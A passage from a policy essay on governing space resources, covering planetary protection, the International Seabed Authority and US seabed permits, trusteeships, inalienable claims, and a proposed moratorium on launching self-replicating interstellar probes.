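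Some scientists have gone further and called the rules unnecessary. The astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2013 that meteorites have probably carried microbes from Earth to Mars for billions of years, so any that could live there already do. This is a serious argument, but a rock might take millions of years to make the trip, while microbes on a spacecraft arrive in months and in much better condition. The Hungarian news report *Titkolózik a NASA?* (Magyar Hírlap, 2025) gives the other usual reply, that biologists keep finding organisms on Earth in places once thought too harsh for life.

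COSPAR has moved in NASA's direction. On 29 September 2026, its panel endorsed a second way for Mars missions to comply, by using a model to show that their risk is no more than 1 in 10,000. Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reported that the Bureau still had to approve the change. The panel had consulted on it for a year, so it wasn't simply reacting to Isaacman. Still, COSPAR would find it hard to keep a standard that NASA had abandoned, because its policy has force only where agencies adopt it.

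A model can fit the rules to each mission far better than a fixed count. It is also easier to manipulate, because small changes to several assumptions can shift the result by a factor of a thousand. Cowing (2026), in *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team*, reports that an outside team is now re-examining those assumptions for NASA, along with cleaning practices that date from Viking. Anyone drafting limits on space resources would also have to choose between a model and a fixed limit. Inspectors can check a limit in tonnes or watts much more easily than a company's forecast that its machines will do no lasting harm.

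Astronauts pose an orders-of-magnitude greater contamination threat than robots, according to a NASA presentation that calls crews "biogenerators". One person carries tens of trillions of bacteria and keeps producing more, and spacesuits and habitats leak. A NASA white paper therefore argues that a cleanliness limit set before launch doesn't suit a crewed mission.

COSPAR insists that its goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars", but it accepts that a crew can't do everything inside sealed systems. NASA has cancelled its interim directive on contamination from human Mars missions. The National Academies' *CoPP Meeting December 2025* (2025) mentions "human exploration zones" as a possible solution. Presumably crews would be allowed to contaminate these zones while the rest of Mars stayed clean, although Martian winds carry dust a long way.

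Private missions make it harder to set the rules in time. Until now, space agencies have decided when to go to Mars, and they could wait for the rules. A company that wanted to send people could go as soon as it had a rocket and a launch licence, and its first landing would do most of the damage the policy is meant to prevent.

### Would it hold if there were money in it?

The policy has held partly because few actors can reach Mars. Only the US and China have operated landers there for more than a few minutes, and their missions take years of visible preparation. A panel of about two dozen people can therefore represent nearly every relevant organisation. According to an abstract on the news site Astrobiology, smaller agencies can now attempt Mars missions too, and private firms are becoming involved. Large-scale industry in space would probably also begin with very few actors, so it might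 share this advantage. But although a small group can reach an agreement more easily, its members may not want one, and a single defector with self-replicating machines could undo the others' restraint.

Scientists who want to find life on Mars also have their own reasons to keep their landers clean. If microbes from Earth got into a sample, the team might mistake them for Martian life and announce a false discovery. COSPAR warns that such a false alarm could also keep samples in containment and lead to stricter rules for later missions. Mining creates the opposite incentive, because a company that takes the best asteroid benefits while its rivals bear the loss.

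Countries quickly become more competitive over valuable places, such as the Moon's south pole. The US and China both want bases on the same few square kilometres there, where crater rims shade ground that may hold ice. In September 2026, after China postponed its Chang'e-7 lander to 2027, Isaacman said the US may have avoided a serious problem, because the Chinese probes could have blocked access to the best parts of Shackleton crater. Qubit's *A NASA vezetője szerint Kína kizárhatta volna az USA-t* (2026), another Hungarian news report, adds that American officials have begun warning of Chinese exclusion zones. Under its policy, COSPAR asks both countries for a list of organic materials at these sites but does not limit how much ice they take.

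COSPAR's policy is weakest in the places industry would want most. Mercury and many asteroids are in Category I, so a company could strip them without exceeding any of the policy's limits. The policy was never meant to ration resources, so its success should be cited cautiously as evidence that voluntary rationing would work.

Public control of missions has also helped planetary protection work. When NASA pays for a mission, it can require the engineers to clean the spacecraft, and they can't take it elsewhere to avoid the rule. Beresheet suggests that the policy is much weaker when a private group controls the payload. Governments could fix much of this weakness by making the rules a condition of every launch licence, but a government that hoped its own companies would win a race for resources might not want to.

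The largest difference is the size of the sacrifice. For planetary protection, agencies have given up a few per cent of a mission's budget, perhaps a tenth for Viking. A leader in space industry that waited for its rivals could give up almost half of the solar system. Ranger is a discouraging precedent, because NASA dropped heat sterilisation once it seemed to threaten the missions.

COSPAR's policy includes one very expensive requirement, which no agency has yet had to face. If the container holding samples from Mars might have leaked and the crew on the ground can't sterilise them, the spacecraft must not return to Earth or the Moon. One earlier plan to bring back the rocks collected by NASA's Perseverance rover would have cost about $11 billion, according to *NASA kick-starts a fresh push to bring Mars samples home*. NASA is starting again with a strategy review in January 2027, while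 China is making progress on its own sample mission, Tianwen-3. Either country's agency would have to give up its samples shortly before they reached Earth if it doubted the container's seal. Fear of releasing something dangerous on Earth would push it to comply, but a country asked to leave an asteroid alone would have no such fear.

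## Holding unallocated resources in trust

A trust would put someone in charge of unallocated space resources, which a ban on taking them doesn't do. In an ordinary trust, a trustee controls property and has to use it for other people, called beneficiaries. If a woman leaves a farm in trust for her grandchildren, the trustee keeps it running, accounts for the money and hands everything over when they grow up. An international trustee could look after planets, asteroids and sunlight in the same way until humanity decided what to do with them.

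Governments have managed the deep seabed under a similar trust since 1994, with the International Seabed Authority as trustee. The US never joined, and it is now preparing to license mining there without the Authority's permission.

### What a space trust would consist of

| Part | In a family trust | In a trust over space |
|---|---|---|
| Property | A farm | All planets, asteroids and sunlight not yet allocated |
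| Trustee | A lawyer or a bank | An international body that may not use the resources itself |
| Beneficiaries | The grandchildren | Humanity, on some definition |
| Duties | Keep the farm in good order and take no private profit | Refuse irreversible uses, license temporary ones and favour nobody |
| Accounting | Yearly accounts that the grandchildren can challenge in court | A public register of every licence, in tonnes and watts |

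Nobody owns the planets, so nobody can transfer them to a trustee. The Outer Space Treaty also bars states from claiming ownership first and then transferring it. A space trustee could therefore grant or refuse permission but would not own the planets, and it would have this power only over governments that had agreed to seek its permission.

Trust law has a useful rule for what the trustee could allow in the meantime. Many trusts pay income to one person for life and then pass the capital to someone else, and the trustee has to be fair to both. If the trust holds a farm, the first person can spend the rent but can't sell the land. In space, sunlight is like the rent and an asteroid is like the land, so a trustee could license solar collectors for fixed terms and save the fees, while refusing to let anyone use up the asteroid belt. The distinction is less clear at very large scale, because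 a swarm of collectors big enough to surround the Sun would need a planet's worth of material.

### Who the beneficiaries are

Treaties usually name states or "mankind" as the beneficiary, and the choice greatly affects how much each person gets. If every state got one equal share, each of Nauru's roughly 12,000 people would have over 100,000 times as much as each Indian. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* calls the ITU's division of radio bands a terrible way to divide a commons because small nations get large amounts of bandwidth, which they can then sell.

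A trust for persons avoids this problem. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays its residents an equal dividend every year, so nobody has to own part of an oil field. The Foresight piece says this works well in Alaska but warns that corruption or gaming could break it elsewhere, and that the headcount would have to be instantaneous. Equal shares were disputed even in Alaska, where the state tried to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan in 1982.

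People born later are harder to include. If shares went to everyone alive on a given date, almost all of those people would be dead a century later, and their heirs would hold the shares. A trustee could instead hold the capital for whoever is alive when humanity decides how to allocate it, and pay only income to people living now.

Digital minds could make any headcount meaningless. If each copy of a digital mind counted as a person, someone who made eight billion copies could claim about half of all the resources, alongside today's eight billion people. One suggestion in the discussion of Plan A's shares is to count all the clones of one entity as a single beneficiary. That seems fair when the copies are made, but much less so after they have lived separately for fifty years. MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on improving the future, counts the rights of AIs among the questions that people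 aren't yet wise enough to settle. A trust could leave this question open, since the trustee wouldn't need a final list of beneficiaries until it handed over the capital, unless it paid out income sooner.

### The moratorium on seabed mining

The floor of the deep Pacific is strewn with polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed making the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of mankind.

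Two years later, the UN General Assembly (1969) adopted a moratorium. Until an international regime existed, states and persons were "bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" in the area, and nobody was to recognise any claim to it. This is the closest governments have come to interim restraint as its supporters describe it. The moratorium covered companies as well as states, and claims on paper as well as mining, but it had no deadline, inspectors or penalties.

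The vote on the moratorium was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). The opponents included the US and the Soviet Union, which were among the countries most able to mine the seabed. They could legally ignore the moratorium, because resolutions of this kind don't bind states. No commercial mining followed, but that is weak evidence that the moratorium worked, because mining nodules wasn't profitable.

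A year later the General Assembly voted 108 to none to declare the seabed the common heritage of mankind, so governments evidently found that principle easier to support than the ban.

Under the common heritage principle, nobody may appropriate the area, a common body manages it, everyone shares in the benefits, and states use it only for peaceful purposes and preserve it for later generations. A miner needs permission from that body, whereas the older freedom of the high seas lets any ship fish without asking.

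### The Authority and its two-site rule

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, created the International Seabed Authority (ISA) to apply this principle. Under the convention, all rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and the ISA acts on mankind's behalf, which effectively makes it a trustee. It started work in Jamaica in 1994, when the convention took effect, and its members now include 171 countries and the European Union. According to Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, the ISA has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001, one of which the contractor gave up. No company has yet applied to it for permission to mine commercially.

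The convention also protects latecomers by reserving some mine sites. A company from a rich country that wants a site has to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA then picks one part and reserves it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the ISA would run. The applicant gets the other part.

This is how two children share a cake when one cuts and the other chooses. If the two parts are worth *v* and 1 − *v* of the total and the ISA takes the better one, the applicant gets

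min(v, 1 − v)

which is largest when *v* is one half. The applicant therefore does best by dividing the area fairly, as long as the ISA can tell which part is better. That is a real weakness, because the applicant did the survey and could keep quiet about a rich patch.

In the asteroid belt, the two-site rule could greatly reduce a leader's share. A leader five doublings ahead of its rival would take 97% of the belt in an open race. If it had to set aside an equally good asteroid for every one it took, it could never get more than half, however fast its machines copied themselves. This limit would hold only if the leader obeyed the rule and somebody kept it from ending up with the reserved half as well.

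On the seabed, companies from rich countries have found a lawful way into the reserved half. Few developing countries can afford to explore several kilometres down, so some sponsor foreign-owned firms. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds ISA contracts in reserved areas through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. Both countries may well gain from this, as Tonga did from its satellite slots.

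### What it cost to win over the industrial states

The US, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the convention in 1982, mainly because of its mining rules. By the early 1990s it was about to take effect with almost no industrial countries in it. Metal prices were low, so nobody expected to mine soon, and in 1994 negotiators rewrote the parts that the industrial states disliked most:

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
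|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Output | A ceiling protected mines on land | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states had to help fund it | Member states don't have to, and it must start with joint ventures |
| The ISA's Council | Most decisions needed a large majority | Groups of states, such as major consumers of the metals, can block decisions |

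The agreement kept the common heritage principle, the ban on claims and the reserved sites. It also offered the US a guaranteed seat on the Council. Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial states then joined. The US signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it.

This was probably a good bargain anyway, because a trustee that nearly every industrial country recognises is more useful than a stricter one that they all ignore. But developing countries had given up much of their control partly to bring in the US, which stayed out. The Moon Agreement, which rests on the same principle, never got a similar revision.

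UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the UN University, still recommends the seabed regime as a model for sharing the proceeds of asteroid mining, especially with developing countries. The regime is a reasonable model for the rules, but the International Seabed Authority (ISA) has never had mining revenue to share, so nobody knows how well it would do so.

### An American permit for the same nodules

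In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issues licences under a 1980 law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Congress meant the act as an interim measure while countries negotiated the convention. The US never ratified the convention, so the act is still in force after 46 years.

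The Metals Company set up an American subsidiary, which soon applied to NOAA. In January 2026 NOAA began to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. The subsidiary did so the next day and raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Part of that area overlaps with the ISA contracts of its sister companies in Nauru and Tonga. The corporate group is therefore asking a government outside the trust for permission to mine some seabed that it already holds under contract with the trustee.

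Other companies followed, and pending applications cover about 728,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico with the most sought-after nodules. The defence company Lockheed Martin holds older American licences for another 235,000, according to UA.News' *US claims to Pacific Ocean seabed areas could reach 963,000 sq km*. Together these areas amount to nearly 80% of the area under ISA contract there. Some of the applications also cover sites that the ISA has reserved for developing countries.

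NOAA told Alberts and Alegría that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states. The United States makes a very similar argument for owning ore extracted in space. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) and the European Commission dispute NOAA's position, and many lawyers think the ISA's exclusive authority over seabed mining has become customary law. Forty-six countries also want to slow or stop seabed mining, mostly because it might damage ecosystems that scientists barely understand.

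By mid-November 2026 NOAA had not issued a recovery permit. It expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would mean that the company had shown that it has the money, skill and plans to go ahead. NOAA would then have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more comments, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), which supports the project. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reported that a NOAA official promised the first recovery permit within 12 months. The company hopes to finish the process by the end of March 2027.

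Courts could slow this down. In September, the Center for Biological Diversity and another conservation group sued NOAA for certifying a separate exploration application without showing the public the relevant documents, according to the center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

Nobody has yet shown that seabed mining is profitable, and The Metals Company is still developing its commercial collection system. The US is acting largely because China dominates the supply of several metals and produced 78% of the world's refined cobalt in 2024. A trust over space resources could come under the same strain long before asteroid mining made money, if one great power feared depending on another.

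### Trusteeships that ended

The seabed trust has no end date, but the UN has also run trusteeships that were meant to end. After the Second World War it placed 11 territories, most of them former colonies of defeated powers, under trustee states. Each trustee had to prepare its territory for self-government or independence and report to the UN, which also received petitions from the inhabitants and sent inspection missions. Italy administered Somaliland under a ten-year trusteeship that ended a few months early, in 1960. The last trust territory, Palau, became independent in 1994.

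All 11 UN trusteeships ended, which is encouraging, but some trustees put their own interests first. The US tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands while it was their trustee. Australia ran Nauru on behalf of itself, Britain and New Zealand, and the three countries stripped large parts of the island for cheap phosphate fertiliser. Nauru became independent in 1968, sued Australia in 1989 and settled for A$107 million in 1993, but the money couldn't restore the island.

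These trusteeships ended partly because the beneficiaries were alive to demand it. People in Nauru could petition the UN and go to court. Because people born in 2200 can't do that today, a trust over space would need an end date or a review that didn't depend on the beneficiaries' complaints.

A temporary start can also make a powerful country's project easier for others to accept. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders set it up under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. He says the temporary terms helped get countries other than the US to join. The US began with a majority of the votes and accepted a smaller share in the permanent agreements, so a leader can give up some control when an interim period ends, although control of a satellite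 company is much less to give up than half the solar system.

### A share that nobody can sell

Plan A's Epilogue would give claims on space directly to people rather than to a trustee, and people could then sell them. There seems to be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of people, although a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, who puts each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of everything within reach, doubts it. At $1,000 each, eight billion claims would cost $8 trillion, less than 2% of the world's private wealth. Many people who need money for rent would accept $1,000 for something they might not be able to use for centuries.

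The LessWrong post that compared these claims to Russian privatisation vouchers argued in July 2026 that the claims should be inalienable, so nobody could sell one, borrow against it or lease it out for a thousand years. It points out that the law already treats some things this way. Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits, most countries ban the sale of organs, and nobody can sell themselves into slavery.

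The argument depends on the claimed resources being used to extend life. A second mansion adds little to a rich person's life, but energy could keep a digital or medically enhanced person alive, and a thousand galaxies might sustain them for about a thousand times as many years as one. On this view, a person who sells a galaxy would be giving up most of their own life. The post also describes a risk in the years before AI takes off. People who expect to keep whatever they hold at that moment have a reason to grab as much as they can and to fight any safety rule that might slow them down.

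A ban on sales would block some trades that both sides want. According to the post, the law already accepts this loss when somebody would be selling their own future, and nearly everyone would find a use for their share, if only to mine it and send the output home. The ban would also need a rule for claims whose holders die. An only child would inherit two claims from their parents, while each of four siblings would inherit half a claim, so a fourfold gap could open in one generation without any sales. Returning claims to the trust when their holders died would prevent this gap and leave something for people born later.

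Some people object to equal shares altogether, because many of the shares would go to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another commenter on Plan A replies that the scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than religious war. This is a good reply, but the trustee would need a way to enforce those bans after handing over the shares.

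Permanently inalienable shares would also be a form of lock-in, because they would settle the division of space for good. A ban on sales makes much more sense during an interim period. The trustee could refuse to recognise any sale until the trust ended, when people could decide whether to allow trade.

### Capture, idle resources and outsiders

Whoever controlled the trustee could give the best asteroids to their friends. The ISA shows how this might happen, because it regulates miners and would also collect payments from them. In 2024 its members replaced its secretary-general after critics accused him of being too close to the industry, which he denied. A space trustee would be less tempting to capture if it could issue only short, reversible licences and had no mining company of its own. Beneficiaries should also be able to sue it, just as the American seabed law lets anyone with an affected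 legal interest sue NOAA. These safeguards would help least at the end of the trust, when the trustee would have the most to hand over.

A trust can also keep useful resources out of use for people who may never want them. This could do serious harm on Earth, where a country might need metals now. In space, a trustee could avoid most of the harm by licensing small settlements, ordinary mines and the use of sunlight. People need so little of the Sun's output that the trustee could keep nearly everything in reserve without leaving anyone short. The harm would grow if the trust became permanent by default, as the American stopgap did.

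The objection about outsiders is much harder to answer. The US isn't a member of the ISA, and the ISA can't stop a ship. Its members have some influence through trade. The Metals Company is trying to secure processing plants overseas, so countries that recognise the ISA could refuse to handle its nodules. Legal 500 also warns that companies mining under American permits face legal risks in other countries. But a self-copying industry in space might never need a foreign port, refinery or customer.

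Plan A's nightwatchman, a superintelligent guard on every interstellar probe, is one way to hold resources beyond the solar system in trust. In Forethought's version, the guard would stay stronger than everyone else in its colony and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could perhaps collect taxes for public goods, and it might switch itself off once people had settled every reachable star. The essay acknowledges that a bug shared by all the guards could endanger every colony, and its writers would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guards would enforce only a narrow code. The guard would bind settlers who had never joined the trust, but only if whoever launched the first probe had agreed to include it.

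## A moratorium on launching self-replicating probes

Nobody can build a self-replicating probe yet, so a ban on launching one would sacrifice almost nothing today. A ban adopted after someone had launched a working probe would achieve very little. The main difficulty is defining such a probe, because a machine that can copy itself is not very different from a good automated factory.

### How a machine would copy itself

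John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder applied to robots, also worked out how a machine could build another like itself. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes his simplest example, a box with a long tail of coded instructions. The box follows the instructions to build a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy. The instructions describe only the box, so they don't have to include an endless description of themselves.

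Freitas turned this idea into an outline of a spacecraft. He based it on Daedalus, a British design for a fusion-powered probe, and it would work in five steps:

1. The craft cruises at 12% of light speed, reaches a nearby star after about 50 years and brakes into orbit around a moon of a giant planet.
2. A 443-tonne "seed" lands with nine kinds of robots. Some dig and refine ore, while others float in the planet's atmosphere and collect fusion fuel.
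3. For 500 years the seed makes more of its own machinery, until it has grown into a 346,000-tonne factory.
4. The factory spends another 500 years building one new probe, which gets its own seed and a copy of the plans.
5. The new probe leaves for another star, and the factory can start on the next one.

The long third step saves a great deal of time. Freitas calculates that the seed would need 390,000 years to build the new probe if it started as soon as it landed. If the factory kept growing for a second 500 years, it could produce three probes every two years.

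In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) argues that engineers are already developing the technology. His group has 3D-printed electric motors and identified a way to print the circuits for neural networks. It hopes eventually to make the motors from asteroid material. He expects a probe to copy itself in a few years at most.

Calling self-replicating probes "imminent" seems much too strong. Besides motors and circuits, a replicator would need mines, refineries and assembly lines that ran without people, and something to coordinate them. Freitas's list of materials for one probe runs from 363,000 tonnes of aluminium to 14 grams of thallium, though he estimated many of the smaller amounts from American industrial consumption. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) calls such a probe far beyond our capabilities and points out that even the simplest bacterium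 can grow, which no Mars rover can. *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (Marinko, 2026) also raises problems with self-replication. Of the technologies needed, computing has probably advanced the most since 1980, and an intelligence explosion might speed up the others.

### Six hours of the Sun's output

If engineers solved these problems, one solar system could send probes to every reachable galaxy using about six hours of the Sun's energy output. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) base this estimate on known physics and what future engineers might plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task that people can do.

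A one-gram acorn can build an oak that makes more acorns, so Armstrong and Sandberg think a 30-gram replicator is reasonable. They take 500 tonnes, roughly the mass of Freitas's seed, as the upper limit. In their plan, a Dyson swarm built from Mercury supplies the energy, at one-third efficiency. Electromagnetic guns or lasers launch the probes, so each one carries only the fuel it needs to brake.

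| How the probe brakes | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies in reach | Time to power every launch | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

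The totals include spares, because a speck of dust could destroy a probe at these speeds. Each galaxy requires two probes of either slower kind, or 40 of the fastest. Armstrong and Sandberg say their weakest assumptions are about dust and rocket efficiency. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group.

The size of the replicator greatly affects the timing, but even 11,400 years is short compared with the journeys. An actor with a Dyson swarm would therefore have plenty of energy for the launches, whichever estimate is right. The probes would also fly straight to distant targets instead of hopping between neighbouring stars, so two or three generations would be enough to reach every star.

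Armstrong and Sandberg did this work to show that the apparent absence of aliens is more puzzling than it had seemed, because civilisations in millions of other galaxies should have had time to reach us. One explanation they consider is that some fundamental limit prevents self-replicating probes from working. In that case, a moratorium would achieve nothing but do no harm.

### Why launch is the step to control

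In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a wave of replicating probes would be unstoppable, as Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts. At a tenth of light speed it could cross the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years. Ellery calculates the number of probes by assuming that each one builds *r* offspring per generation and then keeps going itself. After *m* generations the total is

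N = (1 + r) + (1 + r)² + … + (1 + r)^m

If each probe produced two offspring, one successful launch would lead to 424 billion probes after 24 generations, enough for every star in the galaxy.

Somebody could try to chase the first probe before it arrived. Suppose it travels at speed *v*, and a faster craft sets out after it *T* years later at speed *u*, with both speeds given as fractions of light speed. The pursuer catches up at a distance, in light years, of

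d = uvT / (u − v)

The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so with a ten-year delay only the slowest probe below would still be in empty space:

| Speed of the probe | Speed of the pursuer | Distance when the pursuer catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1.3 light years |
| 50% | 80% | 13 light years |
| 80% | 99% | 42 light years |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1,100 light years |

This understates the difficulty for the pursuer, which would also have to find a small, silent object and destroy it at enormous speed. A radio message would overtake any probe, but the probe would switch itself off only if its builder had designed it to receive and act on such a command.

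A breach further out is worse because people at home would take longer to learn of it. If a colony 100 light years away broke the rules, the news would take a century to arrive, and a response at half the speed of light would take two more. If each probe made two copies every century, one rogue probe would have become 27 by then, each in a different star system. A speaker on an 80,000 Hours podcast argues more broadly that people will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they may want to settle some things for all their descendants first.

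Early probes might be an exception. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, expects any mission launched in the next couple of decades to be slow enough for a later craft to overtake. He would still rather avoid interstellar travel until people have solved the problems of governing it, partly because settlers might reject rules from whoever caught up with them.

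### What could go wrong

If settlers may keep whatever they reach first, they have a reason to spend resources on speed alone. Forethought worries that they might strip whole stars to launch more and faster probes, which would favour whoever cared only about acquiring more, though it says the amount of waste is unclear. Armstrong and Sandberg are more optimistic because they think wasteful habits would evolve over a long series of short hops, and probes that fly straight to their targets would go through too few generations to develop them.

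Copying errors are a familiar worry, and engineers can probably control them. Some researchers have predicted that errors would build up until the probes stopped working, or that some probes would evolve to prey on others. Freitas's answer is to store the plans several times and take a majority vote among three copies. If each copy has a chance *q* of an error at any given position, the vote goes wrong there with probability

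3q² − 2q³

His plans fill about nine trillion bits. If *q* is one in a billion, a single copy would contain about 9,000 errors, but with a vote the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 37,000. Ellery would add error-correcting codes and memory that the machine can't rewrite.

These methods protect against accidents, but they would also copy a design flaw into every descendant, and a builder who wanted an aggressive machine could leave the safeguards out. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes Ellery's proposal for a cap, modelled on biological limits, on how many times a machine may copy itself. With two offspring each and a cap of ten generations, one machine would have fewer than 100,000 descendants. Again, somebody would have to inspect the machine before launch to know that the cap was there.

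Harm to other life is harder to prevent through design. Planetary protection rules set limits for a known destination, but a replicating probe would choose where its descendants go. It would also start mining long before anyone on Earth could see images of the site. Ellery thinks taking resources is ethical if a place is barren or unused, or if its inhabitants agree to trade, but the probe would have to judge on its own whether any of these conditions held.

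Stone is most worried about dangers that could spread between stars. He sorts threats by how far a civilisation would have to spread to survive them. Settling a second planet would protect people from volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts, and spreading across many stars would protect them from supernovae. That leaves threats that copy themselves or have no limit on their range, such as hostile replicators, a malicious superintelligence, or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. The worst is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would destroy everything in a bubble growing at the speed of light.

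He argues that settling more stars makes such a disaster more likely, because any one of them could start it. If each of *N* star systems has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a century, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 billion systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of this happening, the chance that it happens in at least one of them is about 10% in the first century and passes 50% within 700 years.

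The arithmetic is sound, but the physics is extremely speculative. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), Stone estimates the chance that such dangers are real at 20% to 70%, depending on the day. A commenter on his first post thinks settled systems could defend themselves against rogue replicators. Stone partly agrees, except when somebody releases the replicators into uninhabited space and lets them grow, which is what a first launch would do. Another commenter thinks fast probes would offer protection, because no disaster could catch all of them if they were flying apart at nearly the speed of light. That is a good reason to launch eventually, but waiting a century would hardly weaken it, since so few galaxies would move out of reach in that time.

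The independence assumption is just as important. If every colony ran the same well-tested AI, or if advanced civilisations tended to agree about what matters, the risks would not add up in this way.

### A draft rule

A moratorium aimed at these dangers could say:

1. Nobody may send out of the solar system any craft that can build a working copy of itself from material it finds, or that can build another machine able to do so. This applies equally to a group of craft that could do it together.
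2. A craft counts as able to copy itself if new software or designs, sent by radio, would make it able to.
3. Anyone sending another kind of craft out of the solar system must register it publicly and let international inspectors examine it before launch.
4. Anyone running a machine inside the solar system that makes nearly all of its own parts needs a licence, and the machine must depend on a part or a signal that somebody else controls.
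5. Governments answer for every launch by their companies and by AI systems under their jurisdiction, including launches from an asteroid or another planet.

The second clause closes a large loophole. Ellery points out that people could transmit new designs to probes after launch, so a probe could leave with a harmless workshop and receive instructions for copying itself on the way.

The obvious triggers for such a rule all have problems when used alone:

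| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to copy itself | Matches the danger | Inspectors must judge everything a workshop could make |
| Leaving the solar system | Fairly easy to observe | Covers Voyager, and ignores replicators in the asteroid belt |
| Launch mass | Easy to measure | A replicator might weigh 30 grams or 500 tonnes |
| Speed | Fast craft are the hardest to catch | Allows slow replicators |

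Mass is the worst of the four criteria. A speed limit would be a useful addition because it would give people time to correct a mistake. If a craft left at 1% of light speed and nobody reacted for 50 years, a pursuer at half of light speed would still catch it about half a light year from home. Departure from the solar system is a good time to inspect a craft, and its ability to copy itself should determine whether it may leave.

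MacAskill would exempt missions whose scientific purpose has been verified. But inspectors can't observe a purpose, and many scientists would want a self-replicating probe. An exemption should therefore depend on what the craft can do. Its ability to brake is a good thing to check, because a probe that can't stop at its destination can't mine anything there. Braking fuel is also hard to hide, and makes up nearly all of the 35 tonnes in Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest design.

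### Spotting a launch

Ellery notes that X-rays, gamma rays or the shifted colour of sunlight reflected from a sail might reveal a fast spacecraft. By then the craft would already be on its way, so inspectors would do better to watch launchers and power supplies before launch.

For now, nobody could launch a fast probe secretly, because diverting the energy it needs would be noticed. Launching one of the 35-tonne probes at half the speed of light, with a launcher that was 50% efficient, would take as much energy as humanity currently uses in about a year and a half. The 5 kg antimatter probe would take more than three days' worth, even if no energy were lost in making the antimatter.

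A Dyson swarm could power the 35-tonne launch with less than a hundred-thousandth of a second of its output, which no inspector would notice in its energy accounts. A moratorium on probes would therefore be much easier to enforce before anyone captured a large share of the Sun's energy. After that, inspectors would need to be stationed at every launcher.

Slow launches are much harder to spot. An ordinary rocket could carry a 30-gram replicator out of the solar system, and at the speed of Voyager 1 it would take more than 70,000 years to travel as far as the nearest star. If people knew it existed, they would have a long time to overtake it.

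### A flyby, a factory and a seed ship

Breakthrough Starshot, a privately funded project announced in 2016, proposed using lasers to push a sail weighing a few grams to a fifth of the speed of light. The sail would fly past a nearby star and send back pictures. The draft rule would allow this, since the probe has no way to stop and nothing to build with. The lasers deserve more attention than the probe, because their owner could use them to launch something else. A one-gram object at that speed carries as much energy as about 440 tonnes of TNT, so others would want to know where the probe was aimed.

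A self-replicating lunar factory is a more borderline case. NSS's *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) describes how a NASA study team in 1980 imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon that would grow using local materials. The draft rule would allow such a factory, which never leaves the solar system, but would require a licence once it made nearly all of its own parts.

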